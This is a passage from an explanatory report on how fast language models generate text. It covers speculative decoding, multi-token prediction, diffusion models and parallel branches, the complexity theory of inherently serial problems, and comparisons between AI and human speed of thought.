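speedup = (1 − α^(k+1)) / ((1 − α)(k × c + 1))

Liu and colleagues credit this formula to Leviathan and colleagues' original 2023 paper on the method. It assumes that checking k + 1 positions takes the large model no longer than writing one token. In the vLLM tests, c was about 0.125 when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model drafted for a 70-billion-parameter one, and about 0.375 when a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model drafted for an 8-billion-parameter one. With four draft tokens and α = 0.8, the formula gives a speedup of 2.2 for the Llama pair and 1.3 for the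 Qwen pair. The measured gain was also much smaller for the Qwen pair, although its large model accepted 81% of draft tokens on school maths problems, compared with 75% for the Llama pair.

Speculative decoding produces more tokens per large-model pass, but it does not necessarily shorten the chain of sequential passes. With k = 4, a round consists of four small-model passes and one large-model pass, and it produces 3.36 tokens on average. Ordinary decoding needs fewer sequential passes for the same text, but most of the passes in speculative decoding are short.

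Extra chips can remove much of the wait for drafts. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses separate GPUs to prepare the next draft while the large model is still checking the current one. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this was almost five times as fast as ordinary decoding on average, and about 30% faster than the best existing forms of speculative decoding. Like the brain simulator OACM, the method computes ahead and discards the work if its guess was wrong.

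### Predictable text and small batches

The gain depends on how easily the draft model can predict the text. If α falls to 0.5, four draft tokens yield 1.9 tokens per pass instead of 3.36.

Code editing is especially predictable because the new version repeats much of the old one. The software can draft such text without any model, by finding where the last few words appeared earlier in the text and copying what followed them. Liu and colleagues found that copying gave up to twice the speedup of EAGLE and EAGLE-3 when the output overlapped strongly with the prompt. Those two methods draft with a small extra layer on top of the large model. Copying takes almost no time and no model passes, so it shortens the chain whenever the large model accepts the copied text.

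On most other tasks, copying was less effective than the other methods. It improved during long reasoning, as variables, equations and phrases recurred, but got worse towards the end, when the model wrote its conclusion. Different methods succeed at different positions in the text, and the team calculates that an ideal combination could reach a speedup of 4.9 times.

Some researchers loosen the acceptance rule to keep more of each draft. In *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), this raised the speedup for single answers to school maths problems from 1.93 times to 2.43 times. However, the output no longer follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

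The gain also shrinks when a chip generates many answers at once. With 16-bit parameters, an H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 295 tokens per pass, which is 295 answers in ordinary decoding, at one token per answer. If the model checks four draft tokens per answer and predicts one more, the chip reaches this limit at about 59 answers. Beyond that limit, every rejected token takes time that the chip could have spent on another user's answer.

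Measurements in *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) and *AgentSpec* (2026) show the same decline. The table gives speedups over ordinary decoding at the same batch size.

| Source | Method and task | One answer | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | EAGLE, school maths | 1.73 | 1.21 with 128 answers |
| *Margins, Not Windows* | EAGLE-3, school maths | 1.93 | 1.14 with 16 answers |
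| *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* | EAGLE-3.1, school maths | 2.05 | 1.12 with 16 answers |
| *AgentSpec* | EAGLE-3, programming agents | Over 2.5 | Below 1 with more than 32 answers |

The length and shape of the draft explain part of the difference between these results. Liu and colleagues drafted a single chain of three tokens for the result in the table. In a separate test, they drafted trees of 21 tokens, with several alternatives for each position. For a single answer to a maths problem, the tree raised the speedup from 1.65 to 1.85, but the large model rejected more than 90% of the tokens. With 64 answers, the trees made generation slower than ordinary decoding on every task, while the short chains still made it faster.

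*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) says the speedup also depends on the software, the length of the text and how randomly tokens are chosen. Figures from different tests therefore cannot show which method is best.

Ali and colleagues treat an AI agent's run as a batch of one, the batch size at which speculative decoding helps most. But a provider that runs dozens of agents on the same chips is processing a large batch, where speculative decoding helps less, as the *AgentSpec* result shows.

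### Multi-token prediction

Many newer models can draft tokens without a separate draft model. In multi-token prediction, developers train small additional modules together with the main model to predict tokens beyond the next one. The main model then checks these predictions as in speculative decoding, so one large pass can produce several tokens. Training the modules with the main model tends to make their predictions more accurate than those of layers added later.

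Liu and colleagues tested this with GLM-4.5-Air, a 2025 model with 106 billion parameters. On difficult science questions, the acceptance rate was 92% for the first draft token, 68% for the second and 38% for the third. They attribute the decline to the fact that the published model includes only the module for the first position. The software has to run this module again for each later position, so it still drafts the tokens one after another. Even if each percentage counts all drafts, including those in which an earlier token was rejected, the model produced no more than about three tokens per pass on average. The measured speedup was 1.3 to 1.8 times.

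Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that Google released in 2026, gained about as much. On one H100, multi-token prediction raised its speed for a single answer from 204 to 303 tokens per second, a factor of 1.5.

Systems that leave out the check can lose accuracy. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) tested a method that works on several tokens at once and outputs each one when the model's internal result for it stops changing. For two models, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of ordinary decoding. A third model, Huginn 3.5B, did worse on all five tasks, by up to 13 points.

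### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of meaningless tokens and improves all of them together over several passes. The DiffusionGemma Team at Google DeepMind built such a model by retraining Gemma 4 26B. According to its *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model writes 256 tokens at a time:

1. The software fills 256 positions with random tokens.
2. In one forward pass, the model estimates the probabilities of the final token at every position. Each position can attend to those after it as well as those before it.
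3. The software draws a token for each position. It keeps the tokens about which the model is most certain and replaces the others with new random ones.
4. The software repeats the second and third steps until the model is almost certain of the whole block and its most likely tokens have stopped changing, or until it has made 48 passes.
5. The model adds the finished block to its KV cache and starts on the next.

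A block takes about 12 passes on average. The model can still change a token it kept in an earlier pass, but it cannot change finished blocks.

Tokens produced in the same pass may not fit together, because the model gives separate probabilities for each position and the software draws each token independently. Suppose a line of a poem could equally well end in "blue moon" or "red sunset". The model then gives "blue" and "red" 50% each in one position, and "moon" and "sunset" 50% each in the next. Drawing the two words independently produces "blue sunset" or "red moon" half the time. An ordinary language model would generate "blue" or "red" first and then the noun that fits.

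DiffusionGemma reduces this error by limiting how much uncertainty the software may accept in one pass. The software measures uncertainty at each position as entropy, which is zero if the model is sure of a token. It accepts tokens in order of certainty and stops once their total entropy exceeds 0.1. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of about 0.69, so the first of the two uncertain words takes the total past the limit and the software doesn't accept the second. In the next pass, the model can choose the second word to match the first.

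Diffusion shortens the serial chain, but choices that depend on each other still take several passes. A block takes about 9 passes for school maths problems and 17 for competitive programming. Across its developers' tests, DiffusionGemma needed less than 5% as many passes as Gemma 4, partly because it wrote shorter answers.

The table compares speed and accuracy for single answers on one H100. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, and the middle column shows its results in this mode. The numbers below the first two rows are test scores out of 100.

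| | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 26B with multi-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |
| Tokens per pass | 19.7 | 1 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
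| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |

DiffusionGemma is almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction and does nearly as well on school maths, but it scores 19 points lower on competition maths. It regains 15 of these points when it writes one token at a time, so most of this loss comes from writing in parallel. On the customer-service test, most of the loss remains even then, so it must come mainly from the retraining.

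DiffusionGemma also gave shorter answers, averaging about 4,000 tokens on seven of the benchmarks, compared with 7,200 for Gemma 4. At the speeds in the table, an average answer takes 2.7 seconds with DiffusionGemma and 24 seconds with Gemma 4. Shorter reasoning may have contributed to DiffusionGemma's lower scores.

Other diffusion models can do better on such tasks. Mercury 2, a commercial model, scored 91.7 on the same competition maths test and 79.4 on the same programming test at about 600 tokens per second. Its size and hardware are unknown, so its speed can't be compared directly.

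Although DiffusionGemma produces almost 20 tokens per pass, it is only about seven times as fast as Gemma 4 with ordinary decoding. Each pass takes 3.2 times as much GPU time, largely because the 256 positions use many different experts, so the chip has to read an average of about 84 experts per layer instead of 8. This extra work matters more when a chip serves many users. At about 32 or more simultaneous requests, ordinary Gemma 4 produces more text in total, although the developers had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches.

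The number of passes largely determines how fast a diffusion model is. In *UNIFUSION* (2026), a small diffusion model wrote 512 tokens 17 times as fast as an ordinary model of similar size when it used 16 passes, but only 1.06 times as fast with 256. Fewer passes usually mean worse text. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports 1,800 tokens per second with eight passes, close to the 1,850 of speculative decoding, but its text had a perplexity of 35.4 compared with 28.9. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so lower is better. With the 32 passes used for the paper's main quality results, the model wrote only 450 tokens per second, slower than ordinary decoding with a KV cache.

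For this reason, *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends plotting quality against response time instead of quoting a single speed. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) presents this flexibility as an advantage, since a user who can wait longer can let the model refine the same text further.

Training can also improve speed and quality. DiffusionGemma's developers first taught the model to restore corrupted text, then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers while reducing the number of passes. The second stage raised output from 5 to almost 20 tokens per pass, and the average score on two difficult benchmarks rose by 10 points.

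### Parallel branches within one answer

Some parts of an answer do not depend on each other. For example, to calculate the length of a line segment, a model can find the coordinates of its ends and recall the distance formula in either order, and only the final calculation needs both. In the MIT thesis *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, Jin (2026) trained models to identify such parts themselves.

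In Jin's PASTA system, the model can write a marker with a passage's topic and approximate length instead of the passage itself. The software then starts a branch to write the passage while the main text continues. When the model needs the results, it writes another marker, and the main text pauses until all branches have finished. The branches share each reading of the parameters, as the answers of different users do in a batch. Writing passages in parallel shortens the serial chain, because the model doesn't have to finish one before it starts another.

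A second system, Planned Diffusion, combines branches with diffusion. The model first writes a plan, one token at a time, that gives the topic and length of each passage. It then fills in all the passages together over several diffusion steps. Jin tested the system with and without letting passages attend to each other while the model writes them.

Jin tested both systems on 805 varied requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. An AI judge compared each answer with that of a similar model that wrote from start to finish, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality.

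| System | Speedup | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, trained for quality | 1.21 | 52.3% |
| PASTA, trained mainly for speed | 1.93 | 42.9% |
| Planned Diffusion, connected passages | 1.27 | 49.2% |
| Planned Diffusion, separate passages | 1.81 | 44.6% |

Modest speedups thus cost little or no quality, but nearly doubling the speed made the answers noticeably worse.

Ordinary decoding took an average of 367 sequential passes per answer, and Planned Diffusion with connected passages took 160, a reduction of about 56%. Most of this reduction came from parts of an answer that could be generated in parallel, and a small part came from answers being about 9% shorter. The speedup was much smaller than the reduction in passes because each pass did more work and could reuse less of the KV cache. For the version with separate passages, the thesis reports a reduction by a factor of 2.8, but its own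 figures of 367 and 155 passes give 2.4.

PASTA's speedups of 1.21 and 1.93 mean that the branches saved 17% and 48% of the writing time. These savings probably depend strongly on the request, since the items of a list are easy to write separately, while each step of a proof usually builds on the one before. Amdahl's law also limits the speedup here. If half of an answer has to be written in order, no number of branches can more than double the writing speed.

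Branches can also repeat each other if the model divides the work badly. When a user asked for places in the United States to visit in November, Planned Diffusion with separate passages labelled each branch only as part of a list, without assigning it any places. New York City and Denver each appeared four times in the answer.

Similar methods can speed up the long reasoning that models write before they answer. *Parason* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to divide a problem into subtasks or try several approaches in separate branches. It then tested the model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while limiting the longest sequence of tokens that had to be written in order. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model solved 34.7% of the problems, compared with 16.8% before reinforcement learning taught it to use branches well. With a limit of 8,192, it solved 60.3%, up from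 41.8%. The earlier version solved 66.8% with a limit of 16,384, so better use of branches made up for much of the accuracy lost by halving the limit.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained models to write several streams of reasoning at once, each able to read the others as they grow. This reduced response times on most tasks and largely preserved accuracy. The longest stream determines the response time, so the speedup could equal the number of streams only if all were equally long. Researchers have also proved that some problems need long chains of steps, however the work is divided into streams.

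## Which problems need a long chain of steps

Speculative decoding, diffusion and parallel branches can shorten the chain of steps needed to write an answer, but they save much more time on some tasks than on others. Better models may shorten the chain further, unless the task requires a long one. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied which problems many processors can solve quickly and which seem to need a long chain of steps with any method.

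### Adding a list and evaluating a circuit

Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of items in a list. A problem is in the class NC if processors whose number grows no faster than a fixed power of n can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. Adding a list of numbers is in NC because processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 numbers and 20 for a million.

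The limit on processors is necessary because 2^n processors could solve any problem with n bits of input by looking up the answer in a table of all possible inputs. For 300 bits, such a table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Evaluating a Boolean circuit seems much harder to speed up. The circuit consists of gates, each of which turns one or two input bits into an output bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Many gates take their inputs from other gates, and the task is to find the circuit's final output. One processor can do this by evaluating the gates in order, which takes a million steps for a million gates.

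A long chain of gates can sometimes be computed in far fewer steps than it has gates. Suppose each gate passes a single bit to the next, and all other inputs are known in advance. Each gate can then do only four things to the bit: keep it, flip it, replace it with 0 or replace it with 1. Two gates in a row, taken together, also do one of these four things, so processors can combine gates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and handle a million gates in about 20 rounds. But if a circuit passes 1,000 bits from each layer to the next, a table describing what one layer does could need 2^1000 entries. Nobody has found a shortcut that works for all circuits.

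This task, the circuit value problem, is P-complete. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in at most some fixed power of n steps. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can easily be converted into it, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give fast parallel methods for everything in P. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

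*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls problems outside NC "inherently serial". One of its examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, one of eight simple rules sets each cell's new value, based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's value far in the future is still P-complete.

More processors can still speed up an inherently serial problem. Predicting one cell of Rule 110 after 1,000 steps takes a million cell updates. About 2,000 processors can do all the updates in each step at once and finish in 1,000 rounds, a thousand times as fast as one processor. Brain simulations speed up in the same way.

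### What one forward pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that this restricts a single forward pass to problems in TC0, a class inside NC. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, and each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are 1. These circuits can calculate the weighted sums in attention at a fixed depth, so a circuit for the whole stack of layers also has a fixed depth.

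The proof assumes that every number inside the model has at most about log n bits, where n is now the number of tokens, and that the feedforward parts need little working memory. It also assumes that the model does not read its own output. The limit on precision is realistic, since models use a fixed number of bits, often 16. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the result also holds at far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

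| Class | How the chain grows with the input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Stays constant | Adding a list of numbers |
| NC, but probably outside TC0 | With log n or a power of it | Combining rearrangements of five objects |
| P-complete | Much faster, with all known methods | Evaluating a circuit |

In the second example, someone rearranges five cups n times, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so processors can combine the moves in pairs and finish in about log n rounds. Liu and colleagues explain that a network of fixed depth would effectively have to memorise the result of each of the 120^n possible sequences of moves.

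*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates how long the chain in a real model can be. It counts basic operations with at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain in one forward pass is at most 4,490 steps in the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Longer text adds few steps. In the largest model, going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 adds 140.

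### Why parallel training limits the chain

No position in a training text has to wait for the final result at an earlier position. Training can therefore process all positions in parallel, but the number of layers limits how long a calculation can continue from token to token.

Recurrent networks, which were common in language processing before transformers, do not have this limit. They keep an internal state and update it after each token, so they can follow the cups one move at a time. The length of their longest chain of steps is roughly the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 96 layers and 32,768 tokens, that is nearly 33,000 layer calculations in a row, compared with 96 in a transformer. But training has to go through the same long chain. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), a paper on recurrent networks for tasks such as improving code, describes this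 as close to the worst case for current hardware.

Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff. They speculate that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models such as Mamba fit this pattern. They keep a running state but update it in a simple linear way that lets processors combine many updates at once. According to Liu and colleagues, the main types of state-space model cannot solve the cup problem for arbitrarily long inputs in a single pass with a fixed number of layers.

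### How written steps add serial power

A model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, can use each token it writes as input for the next forward pass. This returns the last layer's result to the first layer, so the calculation can continue for as long as the model writes.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that T written steps let a transformer solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The model can write one gate's value at a time and use attention to look up the earlier values it needs. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits per number, and internal lists of numbers whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length. Without written steps, such a model can only solve problems in AC0, a class even smaller than TC0. In the team's experiments,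 written steps greatly improved accuracy on circuit evaluation and on combining rearrangements, especially for models with few layers.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that, for an input of length n, taking a number of steps proportional to log n adds little to what a transformer can solve, while a number proportional to n adds more. If the number of steps may grow with any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. This result lets the model compute with numbers of about log n bits, as in their earlier paper. Both papers show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

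Many short answers cannot always replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) studies a problem in which a model must decide which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point. One sufficiently long chain of thought can solve it. On large networks, a majority vote over many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing, unless the number of chains grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. The result about short chains assumes that the connectivity problem is outside the complexity class TC0, which is unproven.

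However, connectivity in such a network is in NC, so the task itself does not need a long chain. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can solve tasks like this one if it repeats its layers about log n times. The need to write out many steps therefore comes from the model's fixed depth. For P-complete problems, a somewhat deeper model is probably not enough, and the task itself seems to need a long chain.

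### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more sequential steps, and that more parallel computation alone is not enough. They apply this hypothesis to problems including physical simulation, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. They also argue that diffusion models, despite their many passes, gain only a constant amount of serial computation if the output has a fixed size.

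There is a strong case that physical simulation needs a long chain of steps, because idealised billiard balls can carry out any computation through their collisions. An exact general method for predicting them would therefore have to solve P-complete problems. The case is weaker for mathematics. Liu and colleagues compare school maths problems to a circuit whose gates each do a piece of arithmetic. But in the 1974 paper that gave the bound on running time, Richard Brent also proved that processors can evaluate an ordinary arithmetic expression in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of its length, however deeply its brackets are nested. Arithmetic is harder to parallelise when a calculation uses the same intermediate results many times, but most school problems are short.

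The paper cites experiments by other teams as practical evidence. An eight-layer network controlled a simulated human body better than a four-layer network with layers 16 times as wide. On four mathematics benchmarks, longer reasoning gave better results than a majority vote over shorter answers that used the same total number of tokens.

*ParaThinker* (2025) found the opposite with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mathematics competition. Making a single chain longer eventually stopped improving the results, while several chains with the same total number of tokens did better. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the minimum number of steps a problem needs. Once a chain is long enough, a second attempt may help more than further steps.

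*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured depth by the number of equations. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with at least seven. With written reasoning, accuracy stayed between 82% and 88%. This fits the hypothesis, but problems with more equations may also be harder in other ways. Written reasoning also greatly improved accuracy on problems with one equation, so it must do more than provide a longer chain.

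*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that a Gemini model wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan on the planning problems it solved. The paper links this to the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. The steady ratio suggests that the model worked through the plan step by step, but it doesn't rule out a faster method.

### Worst cases, approximations and shortcuts

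All these proofs describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, and they give little information about how a particular model performs on a problem of ordinary size. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may easily solve small cases of problems they cannot solve in general. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) adds that a limit for models of one fixed depth does not show that deeper models would fail. It recommends experiments that vary the task's depth together with the model's depth, number of reasoning steps and memory.

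The proofs also concern the worst case. A problem can be P-complete because some of its cases seem to need a long chain, even if most cases that people care about do not. For example, astronomers can calculate where a single planet orbiting a star will be in a thousand years without simulating every orbit, but there is no general formula that does this for many bodies that attract each other.

Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may cover most practical cases of a serial problem, or give a good enough approximation. For example, a program that plans ahead can limit itself to a fixed number of moves, which also limits the chain of steps. But they also constructed decision problems for which they prove that even a roughly optimal strategy requires serial computation, provided that NC is smaller than P.

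If someone proved that NC and P are the same, the distinction between parallel and inherently serial problems would disappear. The limits on a single forward pass depend on similar assumptions, since nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P.

### The hundred-step argument

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded from how slowly neurons work that the brain can produce complex behaviour in fewer than a hundred sequential steps. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* explains that each step is the time a neuron needs to add up its weighted inputs, respond and pass on the result. This takes roughly 10 milliseconds, so a hundred steps take about a second. People need only about 150 milliseconds to decide whether a picture belongs to a category, which is enough time for about 15 steps.

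Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, used this limit to question the models of the mind common at the time, which relied on central control and symbol manipulation. The brain has around 100 billion neurons, so it can instead do a great deal of work in each step.

One neural step is a chain of several of the basic operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count. For a neuron with 11,250 synapses, as in the NEST test network, weighting the inputs adds one operation to the chain, summing them adds 14 and responding adds one more. A hundred neural steps therefore need a chain of about 1,600 operations, while one forward pass of the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters needs at most 4,490. The comparison is rough because real neurons may do more than add up their inputs and the model's true minimum may be lower.

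The argument applies only to fast judgements. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* notes that when people see a picture for 200 milliseconds, signals in the visual system probably still travel mostly in one direction, while longer viewing also involves feedback. Feedback lengthens the chain of steps by letting the brain reuse neurons, much as a model's chain gets longer when its output tokens are fed back in as input. A person who works on a proof for an hour has time for about 360,000 neural steps, and can also write down intermediate results.

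## How AI speed compares with human speed

Chips run at about a billion cycles per second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second. Some writers infer from this that AI systems could think millions of times faster than people. On the more cautious assumption that a chip needs 1,000 cycles to do the work of one spike, it would still be 10,000 times faster than a neuron that fires 100 times per second.

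### The clock-speed argument

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil objects that a chip does nothing useful in a single cycle. On Nvidia's A100, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Delays like these add up, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least two multiplications per layer, one after another, so

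time per token = 200 × 100 µs = 20 ms

At this speed, the model writes 50 tokens per second, and each token takes about 28 million cycles.

Erdil wrote this when the H100 was Nvidia's newest chip, and models have since become much faster. The 100 microseconds is the time for a multiplication that keeps the chip busy, which providers want in order to keep costs low, and is not a physical limit. If each multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens per second. The Groq system that writes 3,431 tokens per second takes 0.29 milliseconds per token. But even that is about 290,000 cycles at a billion cycles per second, so Erdil's objection to comparing clock speeds still holds.

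A commenter on the post replied that the same objection applies to neurons, since a single spike is not a thought. The brain performs about 1,600 basic operations in sequence per second, by the rough count used for the hundred-step argument. At 50 tokens per second, the largest Gemma 3 model performs up to about 580,000 in sequence per second, or 360 times as many.

Erdil also compared total computing capacity. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that a forward pass of a leading model takes 10^11 to 10^12 operations, so a computer with the brain's capacity could generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at working in parallel. Critics replied that the estimate for the brain counts its internal activity, and that another method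 might get the same results with far fewer operations. Also, the total amount of work a system can do per second doesn't determine how soon it can finish one chain of thought.

### Writing speed and dedicated hardware

Even 50 tokens per second is much faster than a person can write. One commenter on Erdil's post converted it to 18,000 lines of code per hour, at least 100 times as much as an average programmer writes, but conceded that models were mostly limited to routine code. Erdil estimated a smaller gap, with a fast typist writing about one word per second and a model writing about 20.

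Erdil thinks comparisons of AI and human speed mean little if they ignore quality. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but he would say it thinks faster on any difficult task. Another commenter proposed comparing only tasks that both people and models can do, and estimated that models were 10 to 100 times as fast as people on these. Erdil replied that by this logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

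AI systems may also be slow when they first reach human level. Erdil gives the example of chess in 1997. He believes programs running on ordinary computers at that time could match the best players only if they had far more time per move. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough.

An engineer who works on AI chips proposed speeding up models by giving every parameter its own multiplication circuit. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this would take about 310,000 times as many circuits as an H100 has, and the engineer estimated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil objected that a chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about 2 square kilometres, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer would instead divide the model among thousands of chips connected by optical links, but the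 layers would still have to run in order, and signals would have to travel between them. The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a machine soon, because slower systems that use each circuit for many parameters produce more value for the money.

Another reply is that engineers can use far more power to gain speed than evolution could. By one rough estimate, a processor gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain. However, this estimate does not show how many steps a human-level AI would have to run one after another.

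### Gwern's case for much faster models

The essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that the language models of 2025 were still far from the limits of speed. He gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. He lists ten ways to shorten that time and would not be surprised if together they cut it to about 10 milliseconds.

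Some of these methods reduce the number of tokens. Engineers could design a programming language with a vocabulary so large that models could write a whole program in a handful of tokens. They could also train models to reason more briefly, or to do in a few forward passes what now takes a long written chain of thought. Other methods make each forward pass faster, for example by merging layers, running chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, or building the parameters into the circuits.

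Faster hardware alone would probably not cut the time to 10 milliseconds. If the model wrote for the whole 1.5 seconds, it produced 2,250 tokens, and writing them in 10 milliseconds would take 225,000 tokens per second. Sankaralingam thinks even 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second would require new algorithms. At the original 1,500 tokens per second, a model can write only 15 tokens in 10 milliseconds, so Gwern's estimate depends heavily on shorter programs and less reasoning.

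Nobody has tested all ten methods together, and some of them could make the model less capable. Merging layers and replacing written reasoning with a few forward passes both shorten the chain of serial steps, and some problems seem to need a long chain. His figure of 10 milliseconds is therefore more plausible for simple, familiar programs than for difficult ones.

Gwern doubts that anyone will need complicated programs within milliseconds, but he points out that speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors because it sees the opponent's move in time to respond. In financial markets, a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades.

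### Human reading, speech and typing in tokens

People read English silently at an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, according to Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, an analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At three quarters of a word per token, 250 words per minute is

250 / (0.75 × 60) ≈ 5.6 tokens per second

The table compares this with two human rates from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). The last two columns show a model's speed as a multiple of each human rate.

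| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Model at 50 tokens per second | Model at 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 250 | 5.6 | 9 | 180 |
| Narrating a presentation | 160 | 3.6 | 14 | 280 |
| Typing by an advanced typist | 120 | 2.7 | 19 | 375 |

The first row compares a person's reading with a model's writing, but models read much faster than they write. An 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 would read 2,048 tokens in 33 milliseconds, as calculated earlier. A person needs about six minutes to read the same number of tokens, around 11,000 times as long.

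Someone who reads an answer as it appears therefore gains little from speeds above about 6 tokens per second. Higher speeds help agents more, because agents may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before showing the user anything, as AI researcher Andrew Ng points out in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of thought

People do most of their thinking without writing it down, while many models write long reasoning that the user never sees. If a model writes 1,000 tokens per second and produces 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 500-token answer, the user waits 10.5 seconds for the complete answer, an average of 48 answer tokens per second.

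Many of these tokens can be unnecessary. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed AI agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium reasoning effort, but the average task took 127 seconds at low effort and 250 seconds at medium.

However, writing fewer tokens can make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, averaged 492 seconds per task at low effort, where it wrote 1,598 tokens, and 268 seconds at medium effort, where it wrote 4,125. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering text in a spreadsheet through key combinations, and needed 56 steps instead of 32.5. It also scored 33.6%, compared with 57.6% at medium effort.

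### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Information theory offers a unit that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. Their method is to count the possible actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that do not matter for the task. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a typist who writes two words of five characters per second produces

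2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

The rate is similar for tasks with little or no movement. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a record holder who memorised one in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second. Someone who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18. The senses collect around a billion bits per second, so behaviour uses only a tiny fraction of that information.

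Zheng and Meister also list some higher measurements, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts ordinary English conversation at about 13 bits per second, because listeners can predict much of what they hear from context. That figure is an average over a few seconds of unstructured talk and is not a limit on all speech.

The main dispute is about whether to count unconscious processing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes his and Pruszynski's argument that the unconscious control of movement uses most neurons in the central nervous system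 and accounts for most of a person's information throughput.

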